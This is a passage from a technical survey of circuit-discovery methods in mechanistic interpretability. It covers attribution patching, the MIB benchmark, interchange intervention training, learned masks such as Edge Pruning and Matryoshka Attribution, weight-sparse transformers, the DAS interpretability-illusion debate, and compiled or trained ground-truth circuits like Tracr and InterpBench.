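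Second-order correction can therefore save computation only if many components share the same calculation. Zhang and Wang describe computing one product $H\delta$ for all components and then reading off each component's part. Taken literally, this changes what the correction measures, because the product also contains terms for pairs of components. In the earlier example $M=ab$, the shared calculation would give a correction of $\tfrac12$ for $a$, the same as its EAP-IG score, although the single-site effect of $a$ is 0.

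### Learning from a few exact patches

In their October 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues used exact patches to correct the estimates of components they had not patched. They observed that errors on a given prompt are often in the same direction. Their method, Guided-AP, patches 64 neurons in a layer, spread evenly from the smallest estimates to the largest, and adds their median error to every other estimate. It then patches the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates and uses their exact effects instead.

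The median matters because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median of 0.03 is close to the error for most neurons, but the one large error raises the mean to 0.20. The sample also has to be representative. When the researchers took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the total error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B.

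They compared several methods on a layer of 14,336 neurons in this model. The table gives results for the indirect-object task. Error here is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects, so it isn't comparable with the top-5 error above.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Attribution patching, then exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
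| AtP\*, then exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| The same with five steps | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. Guided-AP was far quicker and more accurate. Across 100 groups of prompts per task, its average error was 17% to 26% lower than the error from spending the same time on more exact patches. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so Guided-AP's advantage was mostly in neurons with smaller effects. This matters mainly to researchers who need the whole distribution of effects rather than a short list of the largest.

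Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn each attention head's typical error from 50 prompts and use it to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on new ones. On factual prompts, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models without any exact patches on the new prompts. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. A likely reason is that they had patched heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors there may not have been typical. Even where the correction helped, they project that it would have to be used on about 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved as much computation as the initial measurements required.

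Accurate estimates for separate components don't guarantee a faithful circuit. Suppose a network's output is $\max(a,b)+0.1c$, and all three components go from 1 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one. Noising $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't change the output, while noising $c$ lowers it from 1.1 to 1.0. A perfect estimate of single-site patching therefore ranks $c$ first. But a circuit that contains only $c$ outputs 0.1, or 9% of the clean output, while a circuit that contains only $a$ recovers 91%. Researchers have to run the circuit to detect this failure.

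### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public benchmark that includes this kind of test. It has four tasks: indirect object identification, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and multiple-choice science questions from ARC, a school-level test with an easy and a challenging set. The four main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The published comparisons leave out models that do poorly on a task, so GPT-2 small appears only on the indirect-object task.

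Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, and a private test set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data. Researchers submit a score for each component or edge, and the benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from the highest scores. It replaces the activations outside each circuit with their corrupted values and computes the faithfulness

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

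where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything corrupted. As in Hanna and colleagues' tests, a score of 1 means that the circuit matches the whole model.

A single circuit size would favour some methods over others, so Mueller and colleagues test circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. If $C_k$ contains a proportion $k$ of the edges, the benchmark's two scores are

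$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark approximates each area by joining the measured points with straight lines.

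CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the model and −1 with everything corrupted. If a circuit omits heads that reduce this difference and reaches 5, its faithfulness is $(5+1)/(3+1)=1.5$. The extra 0.5 raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD. The benchmark's own comparisons therefore keep the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and those with the highest absolute scores for CMD. Mueller and colleagues regard CPR as a test of whether a method finds what helps the model do the task, and CMD as a test of whether it finds the whole mechanism, including parts that hurt performance.

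Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises a method for correctly identifying harmful components. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter small circuits before the components they counteract and reduce faithfulness. But they are part of the full model, and an account of its mechanism should include them.

Random scores get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75 because of how the benchmark computes the area. A random circuit restores almost nothing even with half of the edges, but at 100% it is the whole model, so its faithfulness has to be 1. The straight line between these points encloses a triangle with an area of $\tfrac12\times0.5\times1=0.25$. Every method gets part of the area under this last stretch of the curve regardless of how good its scores are.

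The CMD score gives little weight to small circuits, which researchers usually care about most. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to 1% of the edges and 1 from 2% onward, while the faithfulness of another's rises from 0 to 1 between 2% and 5%. Their CMD scores are about 0.01 and 0.03, although the second method needs a much larger circuit. Small differences between scores near zero may therefore matter, and a very small circuit may not work even when the score is 0.03.

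### Exact scores and better circuits

The table gives some of Mueller and colleagues' results on the public test set, with CPR first and CMD second:

| How edges are scored | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| EAP | 1.20, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.02 | 1.16, 0.08 |
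| Exact single-edge patching | 2.30, 0.02 | 1.21, 0.49 | 0.85, 0.36 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark, with a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2 on the indirect-object task. A learned-mask method was competitive on CMD where it was practical to run. Methods that scored individual neurons generally did worse than those that scored edges, probably because including a neuron also includes its share of every outgoing edge.

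For Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task, EAP was no better than random by CPR but far better than random by CMD. The two metrics use the same estimates but differ in whether the signs count when choosing edges. The results probably differ because EAP gave negative estimates to edges the circuit needs.

Exact patching clearly outperformed the estimates on GPT-2 small but not on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the Qwen-2.5 result. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, and the effects of single edges, even when measured exactly, may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

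Zhang and Wang's benchmark results suggest that the number of prompts mattered a lot. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports scores for a five-step correction of each edge separately, which approximates exact single-edge patching. On Qwen-2.5, the correction reached a CPR of 1.76 and a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task, and 1.33 and 0.03 on multiple choice. A good approximation to single-edge effects should have done badly if those effects were a poor basis for these circuits. More accurate single-edge estimates often give better circuits, but not always. The corrected scores beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six combinations of model and task tested. The exception was Gemma-2 on the indirect-object task, where EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.29 and the corrected scores had 2.15.

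Later entries also improved on the gradient methods without estimating single-edge effects more accurately. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark's private test set. One team averaged the scores from three gradient methods and a learned mask, and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. This is slightly above the 2.39 that Mueller and colleagues report for exact single-edge patching on the private set. Averaging may help because the methods make different mistakes, or because some of them respond to joint effects.

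Another team resampled the prompts, discarded edges whose estimated effects kept changing sign, and chose a fixed share of the circuit from edges with positive scores. This method had a CMD of 0.01 on the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where ordinary EAP had scored 0.09. A third team scored whole paths from the input to the output. This method did very well on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but poorly on Qwen-2.5, with 0.57. Arad and colleagues call for more detailed comparisons to find out when each method works.

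*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that the benchmark uses circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs. A method that does well on these components may not do as well on neurons, where estimates would be more useful.

Running the circuit also misses some of what single-site patching misses. In the network with output $\max(a,b)+0.1c$, a circuit of $a$ and $c$ has a faithfulness of 1, so the score does not show that $b$ is missing. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would detect the omission. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has no automatic completeness test for ordinary trained models. They include one only for an additional model whose circuit they built in.

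## Can patching be differentiated and used in training?

A patched run is as differentiable as an ordinary one, so patching can serve as a training signal, and by 2022 researchers had trained networks through patched runs. Researchers estimate patching effects from gradients because exact patching takes too many runs, not because patching itself has no gradient. However, the decision about which components to patch lacks a useful gradient, because a component is either in the circuit or out of it.

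### Training through a patched run

A patch inserts a value from another run of the same network, so the value depends on the network's weights. The later layers process it as usual, which makes the output of the patched run a differentiable function of the weights. In a backward pass, the gradient that reaches the patched location continues into the run that supplied the value, while gradients that bypass the location continue through the run that received it. A weight in an early layer can therefore receive gradients from both runs.

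Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, used this property to make networks follow a chosen algorithm. Their method, interchange intervention training, starts like the interchange tests described earlier, with the researcher matching each variable of the algorithm to a location in the network. The researcher then trains the network until swaps at those locations have the effects that the algorithm predicts. Let $\mathcal{A}(b,s)$ be the algorithm's output on input $b$ when one of its variables takes the value it has on input $s$. Let $\mathcal{N}_\theta(b,s)$ be the output of the network, with weights $\theta$, after the matching swap. The loss is

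$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathcal{A}(b,s),\,\mathcal{N}_\theta(b,s)\big),$$

where Loss is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the algorithm's answer a low probability. If the sum reaches zero, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network in the sense of causal abstraction.

Their smallest example is a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1:

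$$h_1=0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\qquad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2,\qquad \text{output}=h_1+h_2-1.$$

A positive output means "true", and the network is right on all four inputs. In the chosen algorithm, $h_1$ stands for the first input and $h_2$ for the second. To test this, we take $h_1$ from a run on (1, 0) and insert it into a run on (0, 1). Both variables then stand for 1, so the output should be positive, but it is $0.45+0.5-1=-0.05$. One training step on this swap raises the weight of $x_1$ in $h_1$ from 0.45 to 0.501, using the gradient through the run that supplied the value. It also raises the weight of $x_2$ in $h_2$ from 0.5 to 0.551, using the gradient through the run that received the value. The remaining weights change by similarly small amounts, and the same swap then gives about 0.13. The step increases the number of swaps that agree with the algorithm from 26 of the 32 possible to all 32,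 and the network's answers on ordinary inputs stay the same.

A harder task uses four handwritten digits in a square, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images never had certain digits in certain places, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, so the test measures whether a network can handle new combinations.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Swaps that agree with the algorithm |
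|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Standard, plus classifiers that read each digit from the matched location | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Standard, plus new images made by exchanging quarters | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange training, swaps only within the same quarter | 0.09% | 16.88% |
| Interchange training, swaps between any quarters | 93.93% | 94.85% |

In the second row, training the network to make each digit readable did not improve its answers, which is another reason to distrust probes. The last two rows show that almost all of the benefit came from swaps between quarters. Such a swap can put the activation for a top-left 1 at the top right, where the network had never processed a 1. Exchanging quarters of the images supplies much the same information and worked nearly as well. The experiment therefore shows that patched runs can train a network, but it is weaker evidence that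 they teach more than rearranged inputs do.

The case is stronger for a BERT model that judges how the meanings of two sentences relate. Training on rearranged inputs and interchange training both gave near-perfect accuracy. But the model trained on rearranged inputs rarely agreed with the algorithm under swaps, so learning to answer correctly had not been enough to produce the chosen structure. The model given interchange training almost always agreed if the matched location was in layer 6 or later. Interchange training did poorly on a navigation task that required movement in a new direction, reaching only 0.26% on its own and 14.72% with the extra classifiers.

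### Where the gradient disappears

The researcher picks the locations in advance in interchange training, but has to find them in a circuit search. Suppose a component has the value 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the rest of the network squares it. We give the component a score $s$ and keep it in the circuit if $s$ is above 0.5, so the output is 4 if we keep it and 0 if we don't. The table compares this hard decision with a soft one, in which the component takes the mixed value $2s+0(1-s)$.

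| Score $s$ | Hard output | Its derivative | Soft output, $4s^2$ | Its derivative, $8s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 2.56 | 6.4 |

Under the hard rule, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. A training algorithm at 0.4 therefore gets a zero gradient, even though a small increase would take the output from 0 to 4. The patched runs on either side of the jump are differentiable with respect to the weights, so the problem comes only from the switch between them.

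One could avoid the decision by measuring every component's effect exactly and training on the results, but this needs one patched run per component at every step. For the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, a thousand steps with a single pair of prompts would take 32 million runs. Interchange training needs far fewer runs because it involves only a few locations.

The metric can also block the gradient. Accuracy stays flat until an answer changes, so researchers train on a smooth substitute, such as cross-entropy or the logit difference, and compute accuracy afterwards. Sampled text is harder to handle because the software picks one token at each step, and the gradient can't pass through that choice.

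### Learning a mask

The soft column of the table suggests the usual solution. Each component or edge gets a mask $m$ between 0 and 1, and later components receive the mixture $mz+(1-m)z'$ of its original value $z$ and its replacement $z'$. If $M$ is the metric, then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial m}=(z-z')\cdot\nabla M,$$

where the gradient $\nabla M$ is taken at the mixed value. Apart from its sign, this is the attribution patching formula when every mask is 1. But attribution patching applies the formula once, to the unpatched run. A mask-learning method applies it again after every update, with all the other components partly patched, so each score responds to what else is missing. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative for every mask at once.

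A circuit either includes a component or leaves it out, so a fractional mask eventually has to be rounded, which can change the output. In the table, a score of 0.6 gives a soft output of 1.44, but rounding the mask up to 1 gives 4. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this mismatch with the straight-through estimator, which uses the hard 0 or 1 in the forward pass and computes gradients as if the threshold weren't there. In the squaring example, this alone wouldn't help at $s=0.4$, because the hard mask is 0 and the derivative of $4m^2$ is zero there. The method also adds random noise to the score before applying the threshold, so on some steps the mask is 1 and the derivative is 8.

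Like ACDC, a mask trained only to preserve the output with few parts can miss redundant parts. In the OR network with output $\max(a,b)$, it will keep $a$ or $b$ and drop the other. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second loss for the model with the circuit removed, which is lowest when that model gives every candidate answer the same probability. Like Wang and colleagues' completeness test, this loss penalises a circuit that leaves out $b$. Yu and colleagues set removed parts to zero and defend this as the strictest test, although Li and Janson's results suggest that much of the damage comes from inserting zeros rather than from losing the parts' information.

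### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learn a mask for every edge and leave the model's weights unchanged. With $y_j$ and $\tilde y_j$ for the clean and corrupted outputs of component $j$, the input to a later component $i$ becomes

$$\sum_{j}\big(m_{ji}\,y_j+(1-m_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big).$$

Every component now receives its own mixture, so the components can no longer share one residual stream. The software has to store all earlier outputs separately and assemble each input from them, which takes more memory.

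The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. To get masks of exactly 0 or 1 during training, Bhaskar and colleagues draw a random number between 0 and 1 whose distribution depends on the learned score, stretch the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1, and a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0. After training, they use a threshold to set each mask to 0 or 1. Edge masks alone tended to leave too many edges, so they also give each component a mask that can remove all its outgoing edges at once.

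They compared the method with ACDC and EAP in GPT-2 small, on indirect-object prompts from 30 templates. All three methods removed about 96.6% of the edges. The table gives each circuit's divergence from the full model on new prompts, where lower is better, and each method's running time on one H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92, 5.2 hours | too slow to run |
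| EAP | 3.47, 21 seconds | 3.78, 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25, 46 minutes | 0.20, 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows because the number of training steps is fixed. Some of its lead is expected, since it directly minimises the measure in the table, which EAP can't use at all. With prompts from a single template, Edge Pruning did about as well as the other methods at moderate circuit sizes and better at small ones. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that single-edge tests and gradient estimates are good enough for simple tasks. Edge Pruning also recovered the circuits of two transformers compiled from programs, but this does little to distinguish it from ACDC, which also recovers such circuits when the replacement values suit the reference.

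The largest test ran on 32 GPUs and used CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". With only an instruction in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges had an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with the model's 82.00%. With three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges had an accuracy of 87.25%, compared with the model's 89.25%. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model solves the task in partly the same way in both settings. But the first circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of prompts, so the circuit and the model fail on some different prompts.

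### One ranking for every circuit size

Each run of Edge Pruning produces a circuit of one size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn one ranking that works for all sizes. At every training step they draw a random size $k$ and turn the learned scores $S_i$ into masks:

$$m_i=\sigma(S_i+c_k),\qquad\text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i m_i=k.$$

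Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For $k=1$ the masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and for $k=2$ they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask rises with $k$, so the circuits nest like the Russian dolls the method is named after. The masks sum to $k$, which fixes the circuit's size, so the loss needs no size penalty. As training moves the scores apart, the masks approach 0 and 1. With scores of 20, 0 and −20, the masks for $k=1$ differ from 1, 0 and 0 by less than 0.0001.

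All scores start at 0, so every component initially receives the same blend of clean and corrupted values. Arora and colleagues prove that the average result of one plain gradient step from this starting point is a form of integrated gradients. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because the masks are no longer equal.

In September 2026 the edge version led the public leaderboard of MIB, the circuit benchmark described earlier, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It won every combination of model and task by at least 45.9%. The scores average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and a faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. In the earlier example, where the logit difference was 3 in the whole model and −1 with everything corrupted, a faithfulness of 5.6 would mean a logit difference of $-1+5.6\times4=21.4$. Arora and colleagues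 train the masks to maximise the logit difference, and the score rises with that difference. Their result is good evidence that gradient descent finds far better subsets for that purpose than earlier methods did, but not that the subsets behave like the model.

Arora and colleagues also measure how often a circuit scores the right answer above the alternative, using logarithmically spaced circuit sizes so that small circuits count for more. On this measure their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and fell slightly behind for others. Sampling small values of $k$ more often put it ahead but somewhat lowered the benchmark's own score. Two older mask-learning methods did worse on both measures, even with a separate mask for each size, which took about 50 times as much computation.

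The same masks can be trained on sampled text. The score of a single text has no useful derivative with respect to the masks, but the average score over many texts does. If a model writes a good answer with probability $p$, and good answers score 1 and bad ones 0, the average score is $p$, which varies smoothly with the masks. Arora and colleagues use a policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. They sample a group of texts for each prompt, score them with another model, and adjust the masks to make the better-than-average texts more probable.

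They used it to patch weights instead of activations, mixing a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning to find which changes caused a particular behaviour. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, returning 1% of the weights to their values from before fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour. Scores on three tests of general ability changed by no more than three points.

### Training the model to have simpler circuits

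Edge Pruning and the activation version of Matryoshka Attribution study a frozen model, so whatever they find was already possible in it. Interchange training changes the model, so a high rate of agreement afterwards is evidence only about the new model, not about how an ordinarily trained model does the task.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, also change the model, but they don't choose an algorithm for it to implement. They train transformers on Python code and, after each update, keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Keeping or zeroing a weight is also a binary choice, and the method works because zeroed weights still receive gradients and can become nonzero again.

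Gao and colleagues used patching only after training the sparse model. For each of 20 simple tasks, they learned masks that replace as many neurons and channels as possible with their average values. Each mask is a hard step in the forward pass and is replaced by a smooth curve in the backward pass. At equal task performance, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar overall quality. Replacing everything outside a circuit with averages did not harm task performance, but removing the circuit from the intact model badly damaged it.

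One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP detect an opening quote and its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did in both the full sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability.

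These models take far more computation than ordinary ones, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable systems. They have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In preliminary work aimed at studying existing models, they train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In some runs, they insert translated activations from one model into the other and train the sparse model to keep the output close to the ordinary model's, so the training signal again comes through a patched run.

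### Learning which part of an activation to patch

A component's activation may hold several pieces of information, so researchers also patch only part of it. The usual way is to choose a direction $v$ of length 1 and change the activation only along it. If $h$ is the activation in the run that receives the patch and $h'$ is the one in the other run, the result is

$$h+\big(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h\big)\,v.$$

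*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, uses gradient descent to find a direction $v$ such that patching along $v$ changes the output as if one variable of an algorithm had changed. A direction can vary continuously, so DAS doesn't have to make a discrete choice about what to include. But it may find a direction that produces the right output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input. On input $x$, its three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but never varies. The table shows what happens when we patch from a run on 5 into a run on 1:

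| What we patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First and second units | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works perfectly, although neither unit contributes anything in a normal run. The first unit differs between the two runs, and patching along the slanted direction transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which then changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

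They found something similar in GPT-2 small, where they used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name in the indirect-object task. In the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter, patching the learned direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference, whereas patching the whole MLP activation increased it by 8%. A direction learned in an MLP can easily include a part that the model ignores, because the matrix that reads the 3,072 neurons has only 768 outputs and must ignore at least three-quarters of the dimensions. When they dropped the ignored part of the learned direction, the patch removed only 13.5% of the logit difference.

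In the residual stream after layer 8, by contrast, the learned direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, and still removed 127.5% after a similar reduction. Makelov and colleagues accept this direction as real, partly because it fits what was already known about the circuit. They also show that patching one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit of its weights. Such an edit could therefore also activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had found little effect.

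### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as real facts about how networks represent information, and they object to the test of dropping the part of a direction that later weights ignore. Applied to the third unit of the copying network, the test leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and by their calculation the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the only unit that carries the input to the output.

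Their calculation doesn't rescale the remaining part to length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code does. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both the third unit and the slanted direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. Either way, the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in the example meant to illustrate the difference. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer makes the slanted direction play the third unit's role. But they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

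The reply also questions the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer. In their second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction can simply learn to return one answer, and say that researchers should train on many examples and test on others. When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment, the best direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers and the best one in the MLP changed about 4%. Both groups therefore place the position signal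 in the residual stream, but they disagree about what the smaller MLP effect means.

### When the objective inflates the effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a more general account of these results. They compare every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which involves no learning. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activations and $w$ the gradient of the output. For small changes, the effect of patching the whole activation is $w\cdot\Delta$, and the effect of patching along $v$ is $(w\cdot v)(v\cdot\Delta)$. If we add up the second expression over a full set of perpendicular directions, we get the first. A single direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions push the output back. The largest possible effect of one direction is

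$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta+\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big),$$

which is larger than the effect of the whole unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way.

The formula is exact for the copying network because the network is linear. For the first two units, $w=(0,2)$ and $\Delta=(4,0)$. Patching both units together has an effect of 0, while patching the slanted direction has the maximum effect of 4. Patching all three units has an effect of 4, but patching the best single direction has an effect of about 8.3, which would raise the output from 1 to 9.3, well past the correct 5. Training that keeps rewarding a larger output would favour this direction over the third unit.

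DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on 1,168 combinations of task and model, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the prompt. Directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 cases, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large. When they instead trained the same initial directions to match the full effect of replacing the prompt, the median result was within 3.0% of it. Only the objective had changed, so most of the excess came from it.

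Testing on new examples, as Wu and colleagues recommend, doesn't remove the problem. On held-out prompts from one benchmark, the learned direction still exceeded the full effect in 223 of the 224 cases where a larger effect was possible.

In six smaller models, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. The median excess there was 14% of the full effect of changing the prompt. Holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess, so much of it came from changes in where later heads attend. At 4,300 locations, patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Learned directions usually had small effects at these locations too, but about one in ten had an effect larger than 43% of the full effect.

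A defender of DAS could object that the whole activation is a poor standard, because it may contain both the right signal and a second one that cancels it. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked one such case using grammar tasks in which the prompts differed both in the noun and in whether it was singular or plural. When they changed only the number, the excess was about the same. They also point out that if two signals cancel within an activation, the network passes on only the net effect. A learned direction may still reveal information in the activation, but its effect is then a poor measure of how much the network uses that information.

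Their result is also relevant to circuit masks. A mask trained to maximise the logit difference scores higher if it leaves out components that reduce that difference, just as a learned direction scores higher if it leaves out the rest of the activation. Edge Pruning's loss is lowest when the circuit's output matches the model's, so it doesn't reward a circuit for exceeding the model's logit difference. But Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answer.

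## Do these methods find the right circuit?

Researchers can't tell from patching alone whether a circuit is right. When two kinds of patch disagree, the problem may be the circuit or one of the patches. For an independent check, researchers need a network whose circuit they know because they built it in.

### Compiling a circuit from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, as an MLP does. A select operation determines which positions to read from for each position, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. Together, these two operations act like an attention head.

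Miller and colleagues used one of these models, whose correct circuit can be read off its program. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its program writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, then averages those numbers over the positions so far. On "xacx", the first step gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the second gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler turns the first step into an MLP and the second into an attention head in the next layer. It also gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Of the model's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input and two hold the results of the two steps.

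Compiled models are an easy test, so ACDC's perfect scores on two of them are weak evidence that it works on ordinary models. Most of a compiled model's weights are zero, its unused components output nothing, no two variables share a dimension, and it has no normalisation. Lindner and colleagues accept that the models may not be realistic. They also trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to overlap, but the unused components still output nothing.

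### Training a circuit into a network

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained small transformers to contain a chosen circuit. Of the 86 models in their benchmark, *InterpBench*, 85 implement circuits from compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Their training method builds on interchange intervention training, which rewards a network when swapping activations at chosen locations has the effects that an algorithm predicts.

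That method has a loophole. Suppose the algorithm is $3x+2$, and the network computes

$$h_1=3x,\qquad h_2=x,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad \text{output}=h_1+h_2-h_3+2.$$

The intended circuit contains only $h_1$. On the input 1 the network outputs 5, and inserting $h_1$ from a run on 4 changes the output to $12+1-1+2=14$, as the algorithm predicts. Every such test of $h_1$ gives the predicted output. But inserting $h_2$ from the run on 4 changes the output to $3+4-1+2=8$, so a component outside the intended circuit also affects the output.

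Gupta and colleagues therefore added a loss that penalises any change in the answer after a swap outside the circuit. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. Without the extra loss, many components outside the intended circuit strongly affected the output.

Even here, the right circuit depends on the replacement value. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only the circuit's components had an effect, but when they used zeros, some components outside the circuit did too. The extra loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant. Replacing its activation with one from another input preserves that constant, while replacing it with zero removes it.

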